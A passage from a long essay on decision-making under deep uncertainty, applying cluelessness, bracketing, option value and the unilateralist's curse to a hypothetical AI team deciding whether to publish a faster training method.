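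Greaves doubts that maximality captures what is troubling about these decisions. A donkey between two equally good piles of hay can pick one at random without worrying, and maximality seems to put the team in the same position. She considers two other rules. The first is stricter than maximality and permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any probability in the range, so the team may neither publish nor withhold. Under the second, it is indeterminate whether publishing is permissible. She finds the second rule the most promising explanation of why people feel so uncomfortable, but it doesn't tell them what to do.

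Maximality also depends on where the range ends, and the team can't defend the ends much better than it could defend a single number. If the range started at 0.41 instead of 0.39, the team would have to publish. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues against such jumps and for rules that change more gradually, such as ranking options by the midpoint of their values. In the example the midpoint is +2, so the team would publish. But this amounts to setting *p* at 0.5, which the team said it couldn't justify.

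### Two decisions at once

The philosopher Adam Elga found a further problem when a person makes several such choices in a row. Suppose the team has also built a tool that would help governments slow AI down. Releasing it would be worth −8 if faster progress is good and +12 if it is bad, so its expected value on its own is between −2 and +6, like the paper's. Maximality permits the team to withhold the paper and then the tool, even though releasing both would have been worth +4 whether faster progress is good or bad.

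In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen discusses Elga's original version, which uses bets, and replies that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. In practice, the team should list the related decisions it expects to make and choose among combinations of them. Withholding everything is then impermissible, because releasing both is better whichever probability is used.

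### How far cluelessness spreads

In his main argument, about how much maximality permits, Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Saving a life seems obviously better, but it may also change the risk of human extinction through its effects on population, economic growth and the environment, and nobody knows in which direction. So many future lives are at stake that a change of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point in that risk could outweigh the child's life. If even one probability function in a reasonable person's set favours Make-A-Wish, maximality permits giving to it.

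Mogensen admits that he can't prove the range must be so wide, because nobody has a good theory of how wide a range the evidence supports. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time. But he lacks a decision theory that supports those recommendations without understating how little anyone knows.

The team's paper affects AI much more directly than a bed net does. This makes its effect on extinction risk larger but doesn't show whether that effect is good, so the team still faces the same problem. Mogensen thinks that even projects aimed at reducing extinction risk may face it, since there is little evidence that they work.

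The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) goes further in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one option on impartial grounds, which count everyone's interests equally, a person needs reason to think that an idealised version of herself, able to work through all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
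- If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason.
- Everyone's understanding is that coarse, for any two actions.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. The third premise relies on what he calls unawareness, meaning that people haven't thought of some outcomes and can describe others only vaguely. "Faster AI is good", for instance, covers many different futures, so the payoffs of +12 and −8 may be as hard to defend as *p*. The same goes for *k*, since helping safety researchers or narrowing a race also has effects that nobody has imagined.

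DiGiovanni disputes the reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out. Finding one new effect, DiGiovanni argues, should change what people expect of those they haven't found, and there is no reason for the balance to stay exact. The commenter Robi Rahman called this "great news" because information about the direction of an error can be used to correct it. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions at once and that the overall correction is unclear.

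### Acting on other duties

Even if DiGiovanni is right, the team still has reasons to choose one option over the other. His argument covers only impartial concern for all consequences, and he points out that people also care about honesty and compassion. The team may have promised a doctoral student that she could publish the work, or signed a contract that requires secrecy. It can weigh these obligations without knowing anything about the far future.

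But the team has to keep these duties separate from the payoffs. If it counts the promise to the student as another 0.5 units, it has only raised *k* to 2.5, which didn't settle the choice. The team can use the promise to decide only if it first finds that the consequences don't determine the choice and then asks what else it owes people.

This gives the duties unusual weight. A minor promise could settle a decision that might affect everyone alive, because nobody can tell how the decision would affect them. Some people will find that absurd and want a rule that still depends on consequences.

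### Bracketing

One such rule is "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. If the team sets acceleration aside, only *k* remains, which is +2, so the team should publish.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with Mogensen's charities. Suppose a gift to the malaria charity is worth 10 units to one child and a gift to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% after a gift to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after a gift to the malaria charity. Counting everyone, the expected value is 6 for Make-A-Wish and anywhere from −60 to +15 for the malaria charity, so the two are incomparable. If future generations are left out, the malaria charity is better, with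 10 units against 1.

In a companion essay, *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) stresses that this is a different view of what people ought to do, not a shortcut to the highest expected value. On this view, effects that people are clueless about can't override the clear reasons that other effects give them. One commenter objected that it solves the problem "by ignoring that it exists".

A more practical worry is that the answer depends on what the team sets aside. In the earlier breakdown of *k*, help to outside safety research counted for +4 and the tighter race for −4. If the team decides it is also clueless about whether outside safety research helps, it is left with −2 and should withhold. If it is clueless about the race instead, it is left with +6 and should publish.

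Kollin and colleagues offer two more exact versions of the rule, which set aside people instead of effects. The bottom-up version leaves out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the results for everyone else. The top-down version uses the largest sets of people for whom it is clear which option is better in total. If there are several such sets and the better option differs between them, this version does not rank the options.

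Suppose, for simplicity, that the effects in *k* fall on just two groups, with outside researchers gaining 3 units and the company's staff and owners losing 1. Acceleration affects everyone else, by anything from −4 to +4. The team then notices that some of these people are workers who will certainly lose 3 units if AI replaces them sooner:

| | Workers counted with everyone else | Workers counted separately |
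|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | +3 | +3 |
| Staff and owners | −1 | −1 |
| Workers whom AI will replace | – | −3 |
| Everyone else | −4 to +4 | −1 to +7 |
| **Total** | **−2 to +6** | **−2 to +6** |
| Bottom-up bracketing | Publish (+2) | Withhold (−1) |
| Top-down bracketing | Publish (+2) | No verdict |

Changing only the grouping has reversed the bottom-up answer. The top-down version gives no verdict because two large sets now give opposite results. The first three groups lose 1 unit in total, while researchers, staff and everyone else gain between 1 and 9. Adding the missing group to either set would make that set's total unclear.

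Clifton describes a similar conflict about eating less meat, which may spare farmed animals but lead to more suffering among wild ones. The natural solution is to use the finest grouping, which counts each person separately, but publishing also affects who will exist. Clifton considers grouping effects by regions of space and time instead, which may give clearer answers, but these regions don't seem to matter morally. He regards the choice of how to group effects as a central unsolved problem for bracketing.

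Another flaw of the bottom-up version is that it can pick an option that is certain to be worse in total. In an example by Kollin and colleagues, one option is worth 20 units in total whatever happens and the other is worth 11. An event of unknown probability determines which of two people gets most of the benefit, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both people and picks the option worth 11. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason, though *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents the bottom-up version as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

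So the argument that bracketing leaves *k*, and therefore favours publishing, works only if the team is clueless about acceleration and nothing else, and if no group that acceleration clearly helps or harms is large enough to change the result. A team that uses bracketing should try several reasonable groupings and trust the answer only if they all agree.

### Should the team just pick a number?

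Many people think this problem rests on a mistake, because a rational person always has a precise probability, even if she has to guess. Greaves says they may be right. On this view, if one team member settles on 0.45 and her colleague on 0.35, publishing is worth +1 by her estimate and −1 by her colleague's, so they disagree but neither is clueless.

DiGiovanni discusses several arguments for using precise probabilities. One is that the team must choose anyway, so it might as well state the odds it is acting on. He replies that having to choose is not a reason to prefer either option. Another argument is that people who use precise numbers make better decisions in practice. He replies that this is circular, because judging which decisions are better already requires either precise expected values or precise odds over the problems people face.

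A team could also assign weights to the numbers in its range and take an average. Equal weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would give *p* = 0.5 and a value of +2. *A note against the maximality rule* considers someone who puts the chance that an AI pause lowers existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65, and points out that weighting that range would bring back a precise probability. The team would then have to defend its choice of weights.

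The dispute over precision remains open, but the team can check how much it affects their decision. If every member's best guess is above 0.4, they all favour publishing, and only someone who rejects best guesses altogether would object. If some guesses are above 0.4 and others below, averaging them may give an answer, but the team should acknowledge that a different set of colleagues could have reached the opposite one.

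### Would the argument paralyse ordinary choices?

Greaves notes that complex cluelessness is everywhere. There are good arguments for and against a government going to war, having children, and even giving up caffeine, with no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without much distress. She suggests that either people worry too much about cluelessness when they try to do good, or her three conditions don't explain the worry.

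According to DiGiovanni, Ngo similarly argues that people never have complete models of their everyday problems but presumably aren't clueless about them, so it is unclear why they should be clueless about what is good for the world. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how everyday things work and have a record of success with them, but have neither that understanding nor that record for the good of the whole world. Past attempts have repeatedly run into considerations that turned an apparent benefit into a harm. In his view, cluelessness begins where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

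Parts of the team's decision fall on each side of this line. The team knows a good deal about how quickly laboratories adopt methods and what universities would do with cheaper training, because similar things have happened many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence. It is therefore more reasonable to be clueless about acceleration than about the nearer parts of *k*, and the simplest form of bracketing requires this difference.

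### Learning by acting

If the problem is ignorance, the obvious response is to learn more. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tests this response with simulated agents. Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and its code for a competition on cluelessness, and the person who submitted them reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses in each of 500 rounds between ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. After choosing a project, it gets a noisy report of the project's value. An agent with precise beliefs earned about 661 on average. An agent with a range of beliefs, which picked at random among the permissible options, earned about 670, which is statistically indistinguishable. A third agent had the same range of beliefs but took the safe option unless a project looked good on every belief in the range. It never tried a project in 300 runs, so it learned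 nothing and earned 0.

The second simulation removes the feedback. Each agent chooses once between two actions whose values are equal and opposite, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, agents that acted on a best guess did no better than a coin flip.

In the third case, an agent can stay in familiar territory and earn 1 per round, or explore a new area. If the area is good, the agent earns 2 per round from then on. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 once and returns to familiar territory. With 10 rounds left, exploring is better only if the chance that the area is good exceeds 84%. With 100 rounds the threshold is 34%, and with 500 it is 9%. An agent that can only place the chance between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 rounds left, because exploring is better at every probability in that range.

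DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also argued that learning some new considerations isn't the same as learning all those that could change the answer, and that nobody knows how many rounds remain. Even in the essay's own model, the same range is no longer enough to decide the question if the agent can't say whether it has 100 rounds or 500.

A simulation like this shows how decision rules behave in a world that its programmer has specified, but not which of these worlds the team lives in. Also, an explorer can go home, but the team can't unpublish its method. It will see how many laboratories adopt the method, which is evidence about *A*, but it will never see what would have happened without the paper. On the question of whether faster progress is good or bad, the team's choice is closer to the second simulation than to the first.

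The first simulation does suggest that a cautious team may never learn what effects publication has if it withholds every finding until the benefits are certain. The team could start by publishing small findings, whose effects it can observe at little risk.

### When evidence widens the range

More evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities but can also widen it, an effect called dilation. Suppose the team is waiting for a study that will show whether safety research is progressing quickly or slowly, and thinks the two results are equally likely. The team also doesn't know whether safety research mainly needs time or capable systems to study. If it mainly needs time, quick progress is a reason to slow AI down, because each extra month is productive. If it mainly needs capable systems, quick progress is a reason to speed AI up.

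Let *x* be the probability that quick progress favours speed, and suppose that in that case slow progress favours delay, and the other way round. The team has no idea about *x* and puts it anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever the study shows. Before the study comes out,

*p* = 0.5*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.5

for every value of *x*, so publishing is worth exactly +2. If the study then reports quick progress, *p* becomes *x*, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it reports slow progress, *p* becomes 1 − *x*, which has the same range. Either way, publishing is now worth anything from −6 to +10, and the team has lost its clear answer by reading a study.

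Someone with a precise value for *x* has no such problem. If she thinks *x* is 0.8, she will publish after a report of quick progress, for a gain of 8, and withhold after a report of slow progress. That is worth 4 on average, twice as much as publishing without reading the study.

A team that judges each option by its lowest expected value in the range would publish without the study and gain 2. After reading the study, it would withhold regardless of the result, because publishing could be worth −6, and it would gain 0. It would therefore give up almost 2 units to avoid reading a free study. Mogensen cites work by Bradley and Steele showing that this cautious rule can require people to give up value to avoid free information, while maximality only permits it.

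This isn't a good reason to avoid evidence. Before the study, "read it and publish either way" is also worth 2, so the team loses nothing by reading if it can stick to that plan. But it does mean that a wider range after months of research isn't a sign that the research was bad. It also means that a team hoping later evidence will settle the question should first check whether any likely result would.

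### When the whole range agrees

If the acceleration is small enough, the best choice is the same for every probability in the range. With *k* = 2 and *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, publishing is better as long as *A* is below 5. The earlier condition required *A* to be below *k*, which is 2 here. The new limit is higher because the team has ruled out the most extreme values of *p*.

If the team finds that its paper would bring AI forward by only one day, *A* is 1 and publishing is worth between +1.6 and +2.4. The team still doesn't know whether faster AI is good. But if it can defend its estimate of *k*, maximality no longer permits it to withhold the paper.

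## Waiting, partial release and the value of keeping options open

The fourth rule is to wait. The team can still publish a withheld paper next year, but it can never recall one that others have read. A team that expects to know more later therefore has a reason to wait, even if publishing looks slightly better today. Option value is the economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. It can be large or zero, and the drawbacks of waiting may outweigh it.

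### Where option value comes from

The idea that keeping options open has value comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in its simplest form.

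The owner of the land must decide now whether to build on it or preserve it. Building is permanent, whereas if she preserves the land, she can decide again later whether to build. She doesn't yet know which use will turn out better, but she will find out before that second decision.

To decide whether to build now, she needs to put a value on the future of the preserved land. She could work out the average future value of building and the average future value of preserving, and take the larger one. Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts did this. But it treats her as if she had to make the second decision today. Since she will know the answer by then, she should take the better use in each possible future and average the results. This figure is never lower, because an owner who knows the answer can always ignore it. The difference between the two figures is the option value:

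option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The result doesn't require the owner to dislike risk.

### The team's version

For the team, publishing is like building. At *p* = 0.5, publishing now is worth 2 units. If the team could first learn whether faster progress is good or bad, it would publish if good, gaining 12 units, and withhold if bad, gaining 0. That is worth 6 units on average, so full information adds 4.

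The team can't count on getting all 4. Let *q* be the chance that it learns the sign during the wait, *r* the chance that a rival publishes the same method before then, and *c* the cost of the delay. If a rival publishes first, the team has no choice left, and the outcome is worth 2 on average, as if the team had published. Otherwise, the team either learns the sign, which is worth 6, or learns nothing and publishes anyway, which is worth 2. So

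value of waiting = 2*r* + (1 − *r*)[6*q* + 2(1 − *q*)] − *c* = 2 + 4*q*(1 − *r*) − *c*

Waiting is better than publishing now if

*c* < 4*q*(1 − *r*)

If no rival is close to publishing and the team has a 25% chance of learning whether faster AI progress is good or bad, it should wait, provided the delay loses less than 1 unit of value. If there is a 60% chance that a rival publishes first, that limit falls to 0.4 units.

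The 4 units are not the value of waiting. Fisher equated the value of learning with the value of postponing a decision. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning, for someone who has waited, from the net value of waiting. With *q* = 0.25, *r* = 0 and *c* = 0.7, learning is worth 1 unit to the team, but waiting gains it only 0.3.

The formula assumes that *q* and *r* are independent. But a burst of AI research could both settle the question and produce a rival paper, and then the evidence would often arrive too late to use. The formula also assumes that rediscovery has the same effects as publication, though a rival might publish a vaguer paper that helps other companies but not universities.

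Information is worth most to a team close to the break-even probability. At *p* = 0.4, learning whether faster progress is good or bad would add 4.8 units, but at *p* = 0.9 it would add only 0.8, because the team would probably publish anyway. Even if a team knows only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, waiting is better than either publishing or withholding, provided the evidence is certain to arrive, no rival is close, and the delay loses less than 2.4 units of value.

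### Evidence worth waiting for

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the person deciding learns something in the meantime. With *q* = 0, the team's limit is zero, and any delay that has any downside is a mistake. To justify waiting, the team should therefore be able to name a study, an experiment or an event that could change its mind, rather than just say, "We'll know more in a year."

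Most evidence will also be inconclusive. Suppose a study gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. After a favourable result, *p* rises to 0.7 and publishing is worth 6. After an unfavourable one, *p* falls to 0.3 and the team withholds. The average value is 3, so the study adds 1 unit instead of 4. If the study is right only 60% of the time, it adds nothing, because an unfavourable result leaves *p* at 0.4, where publishing breaks even. Some evidence may even leave the team with a wider range of probabilities than before, as in the earlier example of dilation.

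The team member whose view depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk at least knows what evidence to look for. But nobody has measured that rate, and a reliable measurement is unlikely to appear within a few weeks, so *q* for this question is probably well below 0.25 for any short wait.

### Withholding is also partly irreversible

In the land example, one choice is permanent and the other keeps every option open, but real decisions are often less clear-cut. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits and the costs of a decision may be irreversible. A team that withholds its paper for a year can still publish it, but universities will have lost a year of cheaper experiments, and a safety result that arrives after a model's launch can't help with that launch.

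Deaths caused by delay are also irreversible. In the earlier estimate, the paper brings AI forward by ten days because a rival would otherwise publish the method in 200 days. If the rival's date is fixed, waiting 50 days loses a quarter of that gain, or 2.5 days. If faster progress is good because superintelligence would prevent most deaths, the wait could mean up to 425,000 deaths, using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day.

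If faster progress is bad, the same wait avoids 2.5 days of harmful acceleration. With even odds and equal stakes, these two effects cancel out, and the expected loss from waiting is a quarter of *k*, or 0.5 units. But waiting makes information less useful, because the paper can then do only three quarters as much good or harm.

If the team waits for a fraction *f* of the time until rediscovery, everything the paper can do shrinks by that fraction, and waiting is worth

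(1 − *f*)(2 + 4*q*)

This is more than 2 only if *f* is less than 2*q*/(1 + 2*q*). With *q* = 0.25, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than a third of the 200 days, or about 67 days. With *q* = 0.05, the limit is about 18 days. So at even odds, option value supports a short wait for a definite piece of evidence, but not an open-ended one.

A laboratory that publishes but reserves the right to stop also can't assure rivals that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI, because a reversible policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment". Bostrom suggests that early openness might provide this assurance by creating habits or commitments that developers can't easily drop later. Rivals would then be less likely to cut corners.

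Publishing one paper commits a company to very little, so this argument is mainly about company policy. A company could also make the promise in another way and stay free to decide whether to publish each paper. Bostrom mentions joint research ventures and developers owning shares in one another, which would give rivals a stake in each other's success without revealing any training methods.

### Models of learning while adopting

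*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly society should adopt a technology like AI while still learning about its dangers. In its model, an economy can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and the more capable it is, the more damage it would do. Some sectors can't switch back after a disaster. Society learns simply because time passes, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

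Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology that might be disastrous gradually, starting with the sectors where it would do the least damage. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and they would suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

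Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the possible damage grows with the technology. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason for wider adoption.

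This case for waiting decades doesn't carry over to a short embargo on a paper. In the example, 20 years without a disaster lower its probability from 20% to about 8%, but 50 days lower it only to 19.9%. The model also takes the technology's rate of improvement as given, while the team's paper would raise it, so a reason to adopt a fast-improving technology slowly isn't necessarily a reason to prevent it from improving.

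The model is more useful as a warning about what happens after publication. In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause. The team therefore shouldn't assume that other laboratories will use its method only when that is good for society.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anybody uses the technology, though they acknowledge that society might learn more from early adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the best rate of adoption depends on this assumption. In the first of his model's two periods, society may discover that AI does more harm than good, and wider use makes this discovery more likely.

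Suppose the damage from harmful AI would be twice the benefit of using it, and both periods count equally. If society learned nothing from using AI, it should adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 50%. If it learns from use and can stop, the threshold rises to 67%. In the worst case, society suffers one bad period and then gives AI up. Compared with a world in which nobody learns anything, Gans finds that learning changes early adoption as follows:

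| | Society can reverse adoption | Society can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| It learns by using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| It learns from laboratory tests | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

An optimist here would adopt AI even without learning anything more, and a pessimist wouldn't. The team can't reverse publication, so the right-hand column applies. At *p* = 0.5 the team is an optimist, since publishing is worth 2, and the prospect of learning more is a reason to release less at first. At *p* = 0.35 the team is a pessimist, and it might have a reason to release something small to find out whether its pessimism is wrong.

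This assumes that a release would produce the right kind of evidence. People in Gans's model can see the damage when it happens, but the team will never see how AI would have developed without its paper. Gans also expects laboratory tests to work less well when AI interacts with human behaviour, because they detect direct effects but miss how people adjust. No test inside the company can show whether rivals would respond to the paper by racing harder.

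### Forms of partial release

The team can also keep some options open while releasing part of its work. The case for holding back is clearest when a choice is all or nothing. When people can choose how much to commit, expecting to learn more doesn't always mean that they should commit less now, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does in more cases than economists had recognised. The team should therefore compare the particular forms of release:

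| Form | What stays open | What gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo with a review date | Every choice, unless a rival publishes first | Only what employees let slip |
| Private sharing | Whether and when to publish to everyone | The full method, to people who might pass it on |
| Results without the method | Whether to explain how it works | The news that much cheaper training is possible |
| Staged release | The later stages | Whatever outsiders can work out from the early stages |

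Companies have recently imposed embargo-like delays on models. Lotz reported on 30 November that Anthropic would not start pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, until at least January (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Johnson quoted Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Beaumont reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over security concerns (*OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, 2026).

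Anthropic is using its delay to develop new protections. In the formula, the reason to wait is to find out how safe the next step is, but Anthropic also hopes to make that step safer. The team could wait for the same reason if somebody is building a safeguard that will be ready soon and would make faster progress less dangerous.

A review date does little good if the team just repeats its original argument when the date arrives. Before the embargo starts, the team should write down what evidence would change its decision and what it will do if no evidence arrives. It should also lower *q* each time it waits and learns nothing.

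Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that its source of evidence is good, and that a good source would reveal the sign in half of all two-month periods. Then *q* starts at 0.25. After two months without an answer, the source is less likely to be good, so *q* falls to about 0.17. After four months, it falls to 0.1. If no rival is close, the largest loss the team should accept for another two-month wait falls from 1 unit to 0.67 and then to 0.4. If each wait loses 0.5 units, the team should wait twice and then publish.

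**Private sharing.** The team could give the method to a few university safety groups that agree to keep it confidential. This would provide much of the benefit in *k* without tightening the race. Suppose private sharing is worth 3 units if the method stays secret, and has the same effects as publication if it leaks. With a 20% chance of a leak, the options compare as follows:

| | Faster progress is good | Faster progress is bad | Average at *p* = 0.5 |
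|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +12 | −8 | +2 |
| Share privately | +4.8 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of a leak is below about 27%, sharing the method privately is better than withholding it, whether faster progress is good or bad. A team that doesn't know which is true therefore has little reason to keep the method to itself if it can find trustworthy partners. Publishing is still better if *p* is high enough.

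OpenAI used this approach with its language model GPT-2. In August 2019, it announced that four research organisations were studying the full version, which was not yet public. It also published a legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models. But a training method is harder to protect than a model, because a researcher can pass on the main idea without copying a large file. The team will probably also face complaints about how it chose its partners, especially if it chose friends or customers of the company.

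The team could announce how little it spent on training but keep the method secret. Universities couldn't use the method, so the team would lose most of the benefits in *k*, and rivals would still learn that a cheaper way to train exists. If the announcement raised the chance of rediscovery during the wait from zero to 60%, the limit on *c* would fall from 1 unit to 0.4.

If the team wants to announce the result mainly to get credit for it, it can instead protect its claim with a digital timestamp, which proves that a document existed on a certain date without revealing what it says. Gans recommends timestamps for a different purpose, to protect historical records from AI-made forgeries.

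### GPT-2's staged release

The best-known staged release in AI is also GPT-2's. OpenAI released the model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the lab time to analyse risks and benefits. The news site VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's plan to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones".

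This worked to some extent. In November, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest version 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

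OpenAI's option to withhold the full GPT-2 model lost much of its value as others developed similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had publicly released a full-size model, and some developers had adopted staged release themselves. But by November, others had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

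People disagreed about whether the exercise was worthwhile. Zachary Lipton, a critic cited by Whittlestone and Ovadya, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Oren Etzioni, whose institute helped develop Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that AI developers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

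The staged release of GPT-2 is a weaker precedent for the team than it looks. OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam, and it could check for both after each stage. None of its findings help answer whether faster AI progress is good. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that a delay can help if it gives people time to build defences, as it does with software flaws. But there is no similar defence against AI arriving ten days too early.

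A training method is also harder to release in stages than a model. A small version of GPT-2 was less capable than the large one, and outsiders needed money and skill to train a large version themselves. The team's method works at any size, so if the team first publishes results for small models, leading laboratories will soon try it on large ones. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from the first release.

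If the team published the paper now and the code in six months, the leading laboratories, which speed AI up most, could probably rebuild the method from the paper. Many university groups, whose work makes *k* positive, would have to wait for the code. If the team wants a staged release, it should first give both the paper and the code to trusted safety groups, and set a date for deciding whether to publish them for everyone.

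## Deciding when others hold the same finding

The four rules don't account for the possibility that other groups could publish the team's method. The simultaneous proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that other groups may already have it, and any of them can publish without asking the rest.

In 1939, the nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, which could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, but the secret could last only as long as everyone who knew it kept it, and he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could release similar information. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

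### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) discuss Rotblat in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse is that a harmful act tends to happen when any one of several well-meaning parties can do it alone. Everyone misjudges the effects, some too favourably and some too harshly, and whoever judges them most favourably acts for the whole group. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction may have paid too much, as Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

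In the model, each holder's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Suppose publishing is harmful, and the harm equals one standard deviation of these errors, roughly the size of a typical mistake. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each holder wrongly favours publishing with probability *e* = 0.159. With *N* holders, the probability that at least one publishes is

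1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ

The chance that at least one holder publishes is about 50% with four holders, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards publishing, but the most optimistic of five holders overestimates the value of publishing by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. That is enough here to make a harm look like a small benefit.

If the five holders voted and followed the result, they would publish only if at least three of them made the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. Without a vote, the most optimistic holder decides. As the group grows, that holder's opinion becomes less reliable, while the group's median opinion becomes more reliable.

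### When each holder has a veto

The curse works in reverse when all five holders must agree to publish. If publishing would be good by one standard deviation, each holder wrongly objects with probability 0.159, so the finding goes unpublished 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

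Approval inside a company often works like this, because a manager, a lawyer and the head of security can each stop a paper. But competing companies can't veto each other's papers. Suppose five companies have the method and each requires five people to approve publication. If publishing is good by one standard deviation, each company has only a 42% chance of publishing, but the chance that at least one of them does is 94%. If publishing is equally harmful, the chance that any company approves it is about 1 in 2,000. Vetoes inside companies can therefore offset much of the curse between them.

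However, they can't stop leaks. In one of the paper's examples, most scientists in a group think a discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. If each of the 25 approvers leaked the method whenever they favoured publishing, a harmful method would become public 99% of the time.

### When the holders share their mistakes

These results assume that everyone errs independently. Suppose instead that half of the variance in their errors, the usual statistical measure of spread, comes from something they have in common, such as a mistaken forecast that they have all read. The chances of publishing the harmful method then change as follows:

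| Who decides | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Any one of ten | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse because the most optimistic holder's estimate is closer to everyone else's. They also make a vote less useful, since a vote among five people with the same mistaken belief won't correct it. If all the errors are identical, ten holders are no more likely to publish than one, but their agreement is no better evidence than one holder's opinion.

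People who could discover a cheaper training method probably have similar opinions about whether faster AI progress is good. Most of them work at AI companies, read the same forecasts and ask the same few AI models for advice. People who think AI should slow down are also less likely to take these jobs. Bostrom and colleagues notice a similar problem with voting. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired that ability but stopped because they thought the act was wrong.

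Errors about *A* and *k* are more likely to be independent, because each company has different private information about its lead and its rivals' plans. The curse is therefore stronger for these estimates than for *p*, and comparing them with an outsider's is more likely to expose a mistake.

Two holders of a finding may agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions about publishing it, because one gives priority to people alive today and the other counts all generations equally. Neither is making an error. The model doesn't cover this case, because in it publishing has one true value for the common good, which everybody is trying to estimate. A vote between these two holders decides whose values prevail, and averaging their answers doesn't bring them closer to the truth.

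### Correcting for the curse alone

A researcher can correct for the unilateralist's curse without contacting the others who have the same finding. Her decision to publish matters only if none of them publishes, so she should ask how valuable publishing would be if they had all considered it and decided against it.

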